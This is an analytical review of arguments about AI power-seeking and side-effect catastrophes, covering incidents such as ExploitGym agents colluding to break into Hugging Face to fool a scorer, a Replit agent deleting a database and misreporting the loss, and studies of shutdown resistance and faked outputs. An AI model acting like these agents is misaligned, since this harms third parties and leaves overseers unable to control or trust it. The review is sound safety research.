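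An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally will take the first ability, which rules out the bad outcome, while the second leaves a 1/6 chance of it. But an agent that likes only one outcome will take the second ability, which raises its chance of getting that outcome from 1/3 to 1/2. Neither ability is more powerful for every goal, so we cannot predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

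The problem disappears if the agent can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. So if a superintelligent system had a good chance of taking control of everything, we could use the thesis to predict much more about its behaviour than we can for an agent with ordinary opportunities. This is close to Carlsmith's view that the argument for takeover is clearest when a system has an overwhelming advantage over everyone else.

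Even then, Tarsney thinks an agent might not seek power if it expects to do very well otherwise, or if the attempt would mean giving up too much. He also does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he leaves open how hard it will be to give them good ones.

Tarsney adds that gaining power need not mean taking it from anyone. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping another suggests. Each friend then has absolute power over the pizza. Agents with conflicting goals, like Turner's Ogre and Giant, would have to compete for power. Tarsney suggests that future work identify when agents would have reason to disempower others, which the existing theorems do not settle.

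### Reward is not necessarily the goal

The theorems represent an agent's goals with a reward function or something similar, so Turner's later warning that a trained system need not end up pursuing reward applies to the theorems too. Turner and Tadepalli say in a footnote that reward affects how a neural network behaves in new situations but does not ensure that the network will try to maximise reward there.

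In policy-gradient methods, a common family of training algorithms, for example, the agent tries various actions, and the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. The reward determines the direction and size of each adjustment. Nothing in this process requires the finished network to represent reward, let alone pursue it. Similarly, a child whose parents give her sweets for practising the piano may come to love music, or just get into the habit of practising after school, without becoming someone who will do anything for sweets.

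This weakens the inference from the theorems to trained systems. Even if most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown, a network trained on one of them may not follow an optimal policy or have that reward function as its goal. Turner and Tadepalli partly answered this by speculating that very capable agents may pursue goals of their own, and that different reward functions would produce different goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, developers could still redirect the agent by changing the reward, and the theorem about retargetable agents could still apply. But the theorem does not prove that training works this way.

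Other researchers argue that a system could seek power even if it does not want reward. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with ambitious misaligned goals would behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise misbehaviour. This would earn it high reward in training, which would reinforce those goals. After deployment it could seek power more openly. The argument gives a serious reason to doubt that good results in training show good goals, but it assumes a system that already has such misaligned goals and understands its situation. It does not show how often training will produce one.

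Turner's warning also applies to the proposed safeguards. A designer might reduce an agent's reward when it gains power, hoping to make it averse to power. But training might instead teach the agent to avoid only the penalised ways of gaining power, or to avoid gaining power only when someone is measuring it. A penalty on side effects has the same weakness, since an agent may learn to avoid breaking vases without learning to avoid other side effects, such as damage to rivers.

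The problem is smaller for a system that calculates the penalty whenever it compares plans, because the penalty then directly affects which plan it chooses. The optimal agents in the theory behave as if they did this, but a network trained with a penalty might not. So the warning is no reason to prefer a limit on power to a limit on side effects, since either could fail to become part of the system's goals.

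### From open options to catastrophe

Even if the theorems applied perfectly to real systems, they would support only the claim that most goals favour keeping options open. Turner conjectures that when a capable system's plan would be catastrophic, the incentive to seek power is usually the reason. To get from the first claim to the second, we would need to know how catastrophes happen. Similarly, most drivers sometimes break the speed limit, but we would have to look at the crashes to find out whether speeding causes most of them.

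The theorems do not establish how often power-seeking ends in catastrophe. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else. To conclude that a system would take over, we also have to assume that people stand in its way, that it can overcome them, and that it cares too little about them to hold back. These assumptions may be reasonable for some superintelligent systems, but the evidence for them has to come from outside the theorems.

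The theory even suggests that agents would avoid some kinds of damage. Turner and colleagues noted that an agent crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, since this would leave it with fewer options. But this is a tendency across many possible goals, and a system with a particular goal may not follow it. Suppose a system runs a chemical plant, its goal does not depend on fish, and the cheapest method of production would permanently poison a fishery. The optimal policy is to poison the fishery. The system would lose a little power, as formally defined, because it could never again bring about a world in which the fishery is alive. The theorems therefore give us no reason to blame that damage on power-seeking.

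## Could a superintelligent system cause a catastrophe without seeking power?

Krakovna thought a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe without seeking power. In her main example, an AI system in a synthetic biology lab is rewarded for designing novel viruses. It accidentally releases one, and the resulting pandemic kills most or all life on the planet. The system has not taken control of anything, and the pandemic does not help it design more viruses.

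She aimed the example at agent-reward AUP, Turner's final method, which penalises a system only for becoming more able to earn its own reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system can design 10 viruses a year at first and 50 a year after reading some biology textbooks. It is penalised for reading the textbooks, because they raised its ability by 40. When the virus escapes, its ability stays at 50, so it receives no penalty. Even if the pandemic closes the lab and its ability falls to 0, it receives no penalty, because the method ignores losses. A heavier penalty would discourage reading more strongly but would not help prevent the escape.

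This thought experiment cannot show how likely such a disaster is. It refutes the claim that every catastrophe involves a gain in power, but Turner had already allowed for exceptions. The dispute is over how common those exceptions would be, which depends on why the virus gets out.

### Ignorance, indifference and direct incentive

Krakovna's word "accidentally" could describe two different systems. One causes the pandemic through ignorance, because it has not detected a faulty seal in the lab. The other has detected the fault but does not replace the seal, because that would interrupt the work and its reward depends only on finished designs. This second system causes the pandemic through indifference, since its goal neither favors a pandemic nor counts against one.

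A system could also have a direct incentive, where the goal itself rewards the damage. Turner's "evil" goals do this, but designers can also reward damage without malice. If a city paid its fire brigade only for each fire it put out, the brigade would earn more in a city with more fires. A superintelligent system rewarded the same way would have a reason to start fires. Turner's final method might catch this, since extra fires would make the system better able to earn its reward, though few people would consider them a source of power.

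Indifference is the easiest of these to overlook. Stories about wishes that go wrong usually feature a spiteful or incompetent genie, and rarely one that understands exactly what the wish will do to everyone else and grants it anyway because it cares only about the wish.

### Is the world that fragile?

Krakovna also noted that the global catastrophes people fear apart from AI, such as pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change, do not require anyone to take over the world. She inferred that a superintelligent system could trigger such a catastrophe relatively easily without taking over.

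It is hard to dispute that such disasters need no takeover. Climate change shows that indifference can cause harm on a global scale. Hardly anyone burns coal in order to warm the planet, but many people who burn it know that it does. It is less clear that such disasters would be easy to trigger, since people have been careless with pathogens and nuclear weapons for decades and civilisation has survived so far.

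A small team at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer (2025) described the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American. The team expected some people to survive even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

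The team concluded that extinction was possible but very hard to cause, and that none of its scenarios "could happen by accident". An AI system would have to aim at extinction and gain control of key physical systems, such as weapons or factories. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

Control of physical systems and influence over people are both forms of power. The Existential Risk Observatory replied that killing off a population is easy for anyone who already controls it, and that an AI system in control would have billions of years to do it. The two groups disagree about how hard extinction would be, but in both accounts the system needs power first. This supports Turner in the case of extinction.

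It supports him less on catastrophes in general. The RAND team asked whether a deliberate attempt to kill everyone could succeed, so it did not look for accidents. It also ignored any disaster that left survivors, although Vermeer described a nuclear war started by AI as cataclysmic. Vermeer's article is therefore evidence against Krakovna's suggestion that an escaped virus might kill all life, but it is little evidence against her claim that a system could cause a global disaster without taking over.

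Such a disaster might not be a catastrophe in Turner's sense, because he judged catastrophes by humanity's long-term prospects, and survivors who still controlled their future might rebuild over several centuries. If only permanent losses count, there are few catastrophes other than takeover and extinction. Most of us would insist that the deaths of several billion people also count, and under that broader definition there are more ways to cause a catastrophe without seeking power.

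Even permanent losses need not involve a shift in power. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), Turner quotes the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor, who says the very long run will depend mostly on the balance of power between agents and on whether anyone will be able to settle space at all, which a severe nuclear winter might prevent. She expected the balance of power to be most of the alignment problem, but the second factor is separate, because a large share of power is worth little in a world too damaged for anyone to use it.

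On AXRP, Krakovna told Filan that many catastrophic outcomes can be seen as side effects, including the story in which a system turns the Earth into paperclips. That description is fair, but the story doesn't show that a system could cause a catastrophe without seeking power. People would try to stop a system that was dismantling their cities, so it would have to overpower them. Because the catastrophe would involve both side effects and power-seeking, a good impact measure or a good limit on power-seeking should prevent it. We can choose between the two safeguards only by looking at cases like the virus, where the damage brings the system no power.

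### Would a capable system stay out of trouble?

Turner argued that as long as people have power over an intelligent system, it would avoid damage that could get it into trouble. In another discussion, a reader worried about catastrophic actions that bring no power, such as pressing a button that blows up the Earth. Turner asked why a system would want to kill anyone, arguing that it generally has a reason to do so only if killing brings it more power.

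This is a good reply if the system has to go out of its way to do harm. But an indifferent system may choose a harmful plan without any motive to do harm, simply because the plan is more efficient, even if it saves only the time it takes to replace a seal.

Self-interest could still restrain the system. Its lab needs electricity, supplies and probably staff, so a pandemic might ruin its work even if nobody punished it. Suppose the system designs 50 viruses a year, and a safety check would reduce that by 2. Without the check, there is a 1% chance each year that a virus escapes and causes a pandemic that ends the system's work for good. If the system expects to work for another 20 years, it has about 1,000 designs to lose, so skipping the check this year means an expected loss of about 10 designs, and the check is worth doing. If the project ends this year, the expected loss is at most half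 a design, so the system skips the check. Skipping the check exposes everyone else to the same 1% risk of a pandemic this year, however long the project will last.

The restraint is therefore only as strong as the system's own stake in avoiding the disaster. Carlsmith pointed out that a system that does not care about the distant future has little use for power. But it also has little to lose from being switched off later, so designers who make a takeover less likely in this way could make the system more careless. A system might also have little to lose because it no longer depends on people. If its owners have given it automated factories and power stations, a pandemic might not interrupt its work.

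Fear of punishment cannot deter a system from causing damage it does not foresee. If a system has a direct incentive to cause damage, fear of punishment works only while the expected punishment outweighs the reward. The system then has a reason to take away people's ability to punish it, and trying to do so would be the kind of power-seeking Turner feared. A system that is indifferent to the damage has a similar reason to take away people's ability to interrupt its work, if it expects them to try. So catastrophes that involve no power-seeking will mostly be ones that people cannot stop in time or do not see coming.

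### Does competence prevent accidents?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a careful argument for worrying less about accidents. The paper comes from Google DeepMind, and its co-authors include Turner and Krakovna. It defines a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm without the system knowing that it would. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

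When an AI system causes harm by mistake, nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, so ordinary engineering practices such as testing should work about as well as they do for human mistakes. Shah and colleagues therefore expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment. To prevent mistakes, they suggest making systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, checking their actions for safety and deploying them in stages.

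This reply is strong when the problem is ignorance, because a better system would probably have noticed the faulty seal. But the paper is about systems that at least match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. Its conclusion about mistakes may not hold for a system that does things no engineer has tested.

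Greater competence reduces the number of mistakes per decision, but the total can still rise if people let the system make more decisions. If a system makes a tenth as many mistakes per decision as people do, but makes 100 times as many dangerous decisions, the number of dangerous mistakes rises tenfold. Keeping AI systems out of situations with extreme stakes would avoid this, but people might want the most competent system available in those situations, such as in a laboratory that works with dangerous viruses.

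A competent system learns what it doesn't know only if it has a reason to. A factory owner who pays nothing for polluting a river has little reason to measure what is in the water. Similarly, a system whose goal takes no account of disease might be able to find the faulty seal in a second but never look for it. It would then be ignorant because it is indifferent, so greater intelligence might not help much.

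Making a system more competent would not make it less indifferent either. It would calculate more accurately that the safety check is not worth 2 designs. It might understand that its designers would want the check and still not care, as Thorstad's distinction between moral understanding and moral motivation implies. When the goal directly rewards damage, a more competent system would do more of it.

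### What counts as intentional?

Rohin Shah, the lead author of the DeepMind paper, defended Turner's conjecture in March 2020. He wrote that researchers should primarily aim to prevent an AI system from causing a catastrophe "intentionally", without trying to guarantee that it never makes "accidental" mistakes. He thought the conjecture was one way to make this idea precise. If we could build systems that do not pursue things useful for most goals, such as resources and survival, he thought we would probably have solved AI safety. But he called the argument for the conjecture intuitive and "certainly not ironclad".

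Shah's priority makes sense, because a capable system looking for a way past the safeguards is much more dangerous than one that occasionally makes mistakes. But it is not obvious which of his two categories an indifferent system belongs in. If a driver speeding past a school to save two minutes hits a child, he did not intend to, but we would not call it an innocent mistake.

Shah's first priority, preventing intentional catastrophe, covers the system that ignores the faulty seal if "intentional" includes harm that the system knowingly accepts, but not if it includes only harm that the system aims at, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else. On the broader reading, preventing intentional catastrophe takes more than preventing power-seeking, since this system never sought power.

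In the 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues define misalignment as a system knowingly causing harm that its developer did not intend. They include harm that the system does not try to hide, and even a bias that it has learned as a kind of instinct. The indifferent lab system is therefore misaligned by their definition, and their reassuring judgement about mistakes does not apply to it.

The word "accident" blurs this difference by making a system that knew about the danger sound as innocent as one that did not. Someone who accepts that accidents become rarer as systems improve might then wrongly conclude that indifferent systems become safer too. Another objection, raised in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, an online discussion of how to classify risks from AI, is that the word sounds minor.

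### Things that nobody can replace

Turner set aside Krakovna's example of the green patterns in SafeLife, which concerned the loss of something irreplaceable, because the game is not a complex world with many agents. He thought this mattered because the agent in SafeLife is people's only means of affecting the game, so it can protect their abilities by protecting its own. He called such an agent an interface, but he was not sure where to draw the boundary between interfaces and agents that share a world with people.

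Real AI systems could control small parts of the world. Suppose one system has sole control of a seed bank and lets the freezers thaw to save electricity. The people outside still have plenty of power in general, but they cannot bring back a plant that survived only in those freezers. The presence of many agents explains why power-seeking is an extra danger in the real world, but it does not remove the danger that Krakovna found in the game.

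Turner's better reply is that human goals are not very delicate. A world without coral reefs would be much poorer, but people could still get most of what they want. To cause a catastrophe in his sense, a system would have to destroy something that most human goals depend on, such as a breathable atmosphere or a climate where crops grow.

Few such things exist, and most are too large to ruin quickly by accident. This makes Krakovna's argument weaker for systems with narrow jobs. The argument is stronger for a superintelligent system that runs industry on an enormous scale, which could damage the atmosphere or the climate as a by-product of ordinary production. The system's need to survive would not necessarily prevent this, since a computer does not have to breathe or eat.

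### Harm that spreads through connected systems

A system could also do a small amount of damage that other systems then magnify. A power cut does not launch missiles by itself, so other systems would have to magnify the damage for a mismanaged power grid to start the nuclear war that Turner mentioned. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses *cascade* to describe how effects build up across connected components, including AI models, safety filters, databases and the settings that companies and users choose.

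In one hypothetical case, an employee tells his company's mental health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis. The company's server passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a therapeutic reply. A moment of stress has become a high-priority case with a formal report, although each component only performed its own task.

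Long chains are a problem even without such interactions. If each of ten components independently makes an error 1% of the time, the chain contains at least one error about 10% of the time. Neumann and Singh are more concerned with errors that depend on each other. Two components may each work well alone but cause harm in combination, so testing them separately will not reveal the problem. AI agents could make harmful combinations harder to test for, because they may choose tools and services as they work, so nobody knows the full chain beforehand.

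If this is right, competence makes up for missing information less than it first appears. A superintelligent grid controller might understand electricity perfectly and still not know how a military warning system on the same network will respond to a power cut. Much of the relevant information belongs to other organisations, each of which sees only its own part of the chain. Carlsmith expected people to contain this sort of damage mainly because they could find the cause and correct it, which is harder when they lack the same information.

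Neumann and Singh's argument is mainly conceptual. They cite evidence that performance gets worse when small AI models work in sequence, but their chatbot example is only an illustration. They also note that components can dampen or cancel each other's effects as well as amplify them, and a well-designed grid has circuit breakers to limit such effects. Their work gives auditors a good reason to test whole chains of components, but it does not show how often a small fault would lead to a global disaster such as nuclear war, rather than a minor harm such as an unnecessary report in a personnel file.

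## When today's AI agents cause harm, are they seeking power?

Turner and Krakovna argued mostly from imagined cases, because few AI systems in 2020 could do much harm by themselves. Companies now run AI agents, which are language models that use software tools and can work for days with little supervision. Some have caused harm that people could investigate. In the cases from 2025 and 2026, an agent destroyed something through carelessness, gained unauthorised access because it might help with a task, or resisted being stopped. Careless damage fits Krakovna's concern about side effects, and resistance to being stopped fits Turner's concern about power. Gaining unauthorised access to complete a task is harder to classify.

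### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's AI coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. After the deletion, the agent told him the data was gone for good, but he was able to restore it.

The agent gained nothing from this, since it could already edit the database and afterwards had less to work with. A limit on power would therefore have given it no reason to hold back, while an impact measure that counted lost records would have. It is harder to tell whether the agent misunderstood what it was doing or gave too little weight to Lemkin's instruction. It told him it had panicked, but a language model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause. The damage was also the kind Carlsmith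 expected people to contain, since Lemkin noticed it quickly and could undo it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A much more serious incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit security flaws in software. Each task specifies a flaw that the agent has to use to obtain a secret text called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without free access to the internet. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out how capable the models were.

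Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

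OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity six days later.

The agents' misbehavior began with tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among these 198. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without exploiting the flaws. But they wrongly believed that the scorer, the program that marks their work, would read a record of everything they had done and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data about how the scorer worked, so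 that they could fool it.

Wijk and colleagues looked at the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, 66 had a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Most had several motives, but learning about the scorer was the main one for about 60. An AI model assigned these labels from the transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check its work closely.

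OpenAI said instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues thought that fooling the scorer mattered more, partly because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. The difference matters for whether the agents were seeking power, because fooling the scorer would let an agent pass any task in the test, whereas a stolen solution helps with only one.

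### Did the agents know they were doing wrong?

In August 2026, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account, told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

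Carreira may still have been right about the lack of malice. A student who breaks into a school office to read an exam paper may leave everything else untouched, but he knows he should not be there. Some agents showed restraint. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using the access it had obtained. A third asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulative.

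These were exceptions. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Agents considered alerting a human in only three to six cases, and none did so. Most of the agents were closer to indifferent than ignorant, because they understood that they lacked permission but this had little effect on their choices.

### Power-seeking in miniature, or the side effect of a score?

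There is a good case for calling this power-seeking. The agents gained credentials, computers and administrator rights, which are useful for many goals. They often had no clear idea how the attack would help, and hoped only to find something interesting to share. One of the main coordinators reasoned that even if it found nothing for its own task, it had a large budget left and could help the others. In an earlier round of tests that began in June, agents had also gained lasting administrator-level control of one of OpenAI's internal services.

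Agents with many different tasks pursued the same means, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But they all had to satisfy the same scorer, so their goals differed much less than those of a surgeon and a cellist. They also recruited and copied each other. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. Because the agents influenced each other, their behavior is much weaker evidence for the thesis than 700 independent decisions would be.

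OpenAI favoured the other reading, calling the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations" and explaining them as *reward hacking*, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. On this view, the agents were trying to get a passing score and attacked Hugging Face only in pursuit of it. Their behaviour after the break-in fits this explanation. An agent that had assigned much of the earlier work lost interest once the attack turned up no connection to the test's targets. After Hugging Face locked the agents out, one decided to wait, and another told the rest that its access no longer worked.

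But we would also expect an agent that seeks power only as a means to something else to lose interest in power that turns out to be useless. The loss of interest is evidence that the agents did not value power for its own sake, and neither Turner nor Carlsmith had claimed they would. So OpenAI's explanation of the motive is compatible with power-seeking as Turner defined it.

The break-in also differs from a robot breaking a vase, because these agents attacked Hugging Face on purpose, thinking it might help. Hugging Face lost private data and had to repair its systems, a side effect that the task did not require and the scorer did not count. A good limit on power and a good impact measure should both have discouraged the attack, so the incident gives little reason to choose one over the other.

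How much power the agents gained depends on how we measure it. They seem to have learned almost nothing useful about the scorer from their access to Hugging Face, so under Turner's final method, which is based only on the agent's own goal, a penalty for what they actually gained would have been tiny. A penalty for what they expected to gain might have been larger, though many of them had only a vague hope that the access would help. If we define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, control of 41 servers is a substantial gain whether or not it helps with the test.

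### Did training teach them to do it?

OpenAI also looked at the models' behavior in training and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it got hold of the original, copied it, and received a reward. In one of these runs, agents had also probed their surroundings more and more, particularly when the tools they expected were missing, and had sometimes earned rewards this way.

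This fits Turner's later warning that a trained system does not necessarily want reward. The agents may have looked for a way out of an impossible task partly because that had worked before. Habit cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents reasoned at length in the transcripts about why access would be useful, but training may have rewarded this kind of reasoning too.

If so, the incident is weaker evidence for the theorems on power-seeking. The theorems describe an incentive that exists even when training doesn't reward agents for reaching beyond their limits, but here it had. This is discouraging in another way, because OpenAI did not intend to reward this behavior. It said that when training on such a large scale, it is difficult to make sure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

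### Resistance to being stopped

An agent that prevents people from switching it off provides more direct evidence for Turner's concern. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), from the non-profit Palisade Research, tested for this by giving models a simple task and warning them that a shutdown would interrupt it. Several models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when instructed not to. The highest rate of interference in any version of the test was 97%, but the rate depended heavily on how the instructions were worded.

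Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, offered a more innocent explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. The models had been told both to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, and it may have been unclear which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated clearly that the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting. Schlatter and colleagues also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model.

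Neither explanation requires a model to care about its own survival. A worker who ignores the fire alarm to finish an email may think the email matters more, or that the alarm is a drill. But a sufficiently capable model that resists shutdown only to finish its task would still be dangerous, because Turner's argument applies to this kind of instrumental reason.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did little to protect themselves. Some crashed or ended their own runs in risky experiments to collect information for the others. One reasoned that its chance of success was already close to zero, so sacrificing itself was rational. This is consistent with the theory that agents value survival as a means to their goals, since an agent that cannot pass its task has little use for more time. But it also means that if many agents share a goal, each may be willing to let people switch it off while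 the group continues. A test that gives one agent a reason to avoid shutdown would not detect this.

The agents were less willing to accept other kinds of control. They often reasoned about how to get around automated security checks, but rarely about how to hide from people. Agents faked outputs in at least 7% of the transcripts. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, which the agents said were meant to fool the scorer. The investigators could not rule out subtler fakes.

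### Are failures systematic or random?

The debate between Turner and Krakovna mostly concerns systems that pursue goals competently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models might more often fail by behaving inconsistently. They did the research through a fellowship programme run by the AI company Anthropic. In one of their examples, the model Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

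They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose a man weighs 70 kg. If his scale always reads 72 kg, its squared error is 4, all from bias. If it reads 68 kg half the time and 72 kg the other half, its average squared error is also 4, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues defined *error incoherence* as variance divided by total error, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

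They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about safety. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. To check that this wasn't just because harder questions take longer, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about as accurate.

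Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or slightly less consistent. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. As they made these models larger, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

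Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. If they are right, Krakovna's side has a stronger case, since an erratic system could do great damage without seeking power. But they made an important exception for reward hacking, writing that if designers reward the wrong thing, more capable models may pursue it more consistently. They believed their own tasks did not have this problem, whereas the agents at OpenAI were trying to pass a test that many of them could not pass honestly.

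### Objections to the "hot mess" results

RobertM criticized the paper in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. His best objection is that a model can be almost perfect and still be highly incoherent by this definition. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 makes hardly any errors, but practically all of its error is variance. By the same definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. He also thought that most of the experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving with size, and that small models failing at a mathematical exercise was not evidence about misaligned goals.

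Another LessWrong post, *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, questioned the result about longer reasoning. It argued that on many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers seem plausible, while a long one can make several seem plausible. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whatever the model. A third post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepted the main finding but argued that the measure combines several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

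One of the researchers replied to RobertM that some of their writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. Another apologised for a hasty blog post but defended the research. He expected measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent, and say the effect of longer reasoning is their most robust finding.

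The definition has a further problem when the failure is rare but serious. Suppose a test scores each run as 1 if an agent breaks into systems outside its task and 0 if it does not, with 0 as the correct result. If the agent attacks in a fraction *p* of runs, its average squared error is *p*. Of this, *p*² is squared bias and *p*(1 − *p*) is variance, so its incoherence is 1 − *p*. An agent that attacks in 20% of runs is therefore 80% incoherent, and one that attacks in 5% is 95% incoherent. Both would count as mostly incoherent, even though completing such an attack takes a series of steps that all serve the same end. If one successful attack is enough for a catastrophe, the agent's behavior in its other runs offers little reassurance.

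### From these agents to superintelligent systems

None of these agents had a realistic chance of taking over the world, so we cannot infer much from their not trying. An agent that gives up when Hugging Face locks it out might behave differently if nobody could lock it out, just as Carlsmith's employee steals only when she is almost certain to get away with it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

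The break-in may also make agents seem more dangerous than they are in ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving agents the instructions and software from its commercial products could make them more than 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. This is encouraging, but such agents run in enormous numbers. If the rate fell from 10% to 0.1%, for example, a million runs would still produce 1,000 break-ins. A superintelligent system might also treat its instructions as an obstacle, as these agents treated the rules of the test.

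Investigators could study the agents' motives because the agents wrote out their reasoning and made little effort to hide it from people. But there was too much to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They acknowledged that the model made mistakes and could have misled them. A system far more intelligent than its investigators might leave no record that they could understand or trust.

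We also can't count these cases to find out which route to catastrophe is more likely. OpenAI was testing hacking, where the obvious way to misbehave is to gain access to something, and nobody tests whether an experimental agent is careless by giving it control of a virus laboratory. The incidents were also small compared with the disasters that Turner and Krakovna had in mind, and small losses may have different causes from large ones. For example, most claims to a home insurer in an earthquake zone may be for burst pipes and broken windows, even though an earthquake is what could bankrupt it.

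## How do impact measures work, and how well do they prevent side effects?

Most impact penalties share one formula, in which the agent receives at each step

total reward = task reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

A designer has to choose the baseline, a function d that measures how far the world is from it, and the penalty weight λ.

The weight on the penalty allows an agent to make some irreversible changes and not others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares an agent that could break a vase by taking the shortest path with an agent that has to make an omelette. Going around the vase takes only a little longer, so a moderate penalty is enough to protect it. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. A ban on all irreversible changes would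 prevent the agent from making the omelette at all.

### A world where the AI stayed off

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) proposed an early impact measure for AI systems so powerful that even a goal like filtering spam could be dangerous. Their baseline is a world in which the AI is never switched on. To make this a real possibility, they suggested sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI would then compare its predictions for the world if the signal arrives and if the gas blocks it.

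The trouble is that everything an AI does changes the world, if only by moving a few atoms. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world with millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is

R = the largest value of |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|

where V is any possible combination of these facts, and the two terms are its probabilities with the AI on and off. Because the formula compares probabilities, an AI can make breakfast for a capricious voter without a large penalty, even if the breakfast happens to decide a close election. The AI could not have predicted that result, so it hardly changes the probabilities.

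They hoped that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of these facts, which would make their impact measure a defence against takeover too. But they noted that an extremely powerful AI might take control of the world and then set the facts to any values. The penalty therefore has to work before the AI takes control.

### Compared with what?

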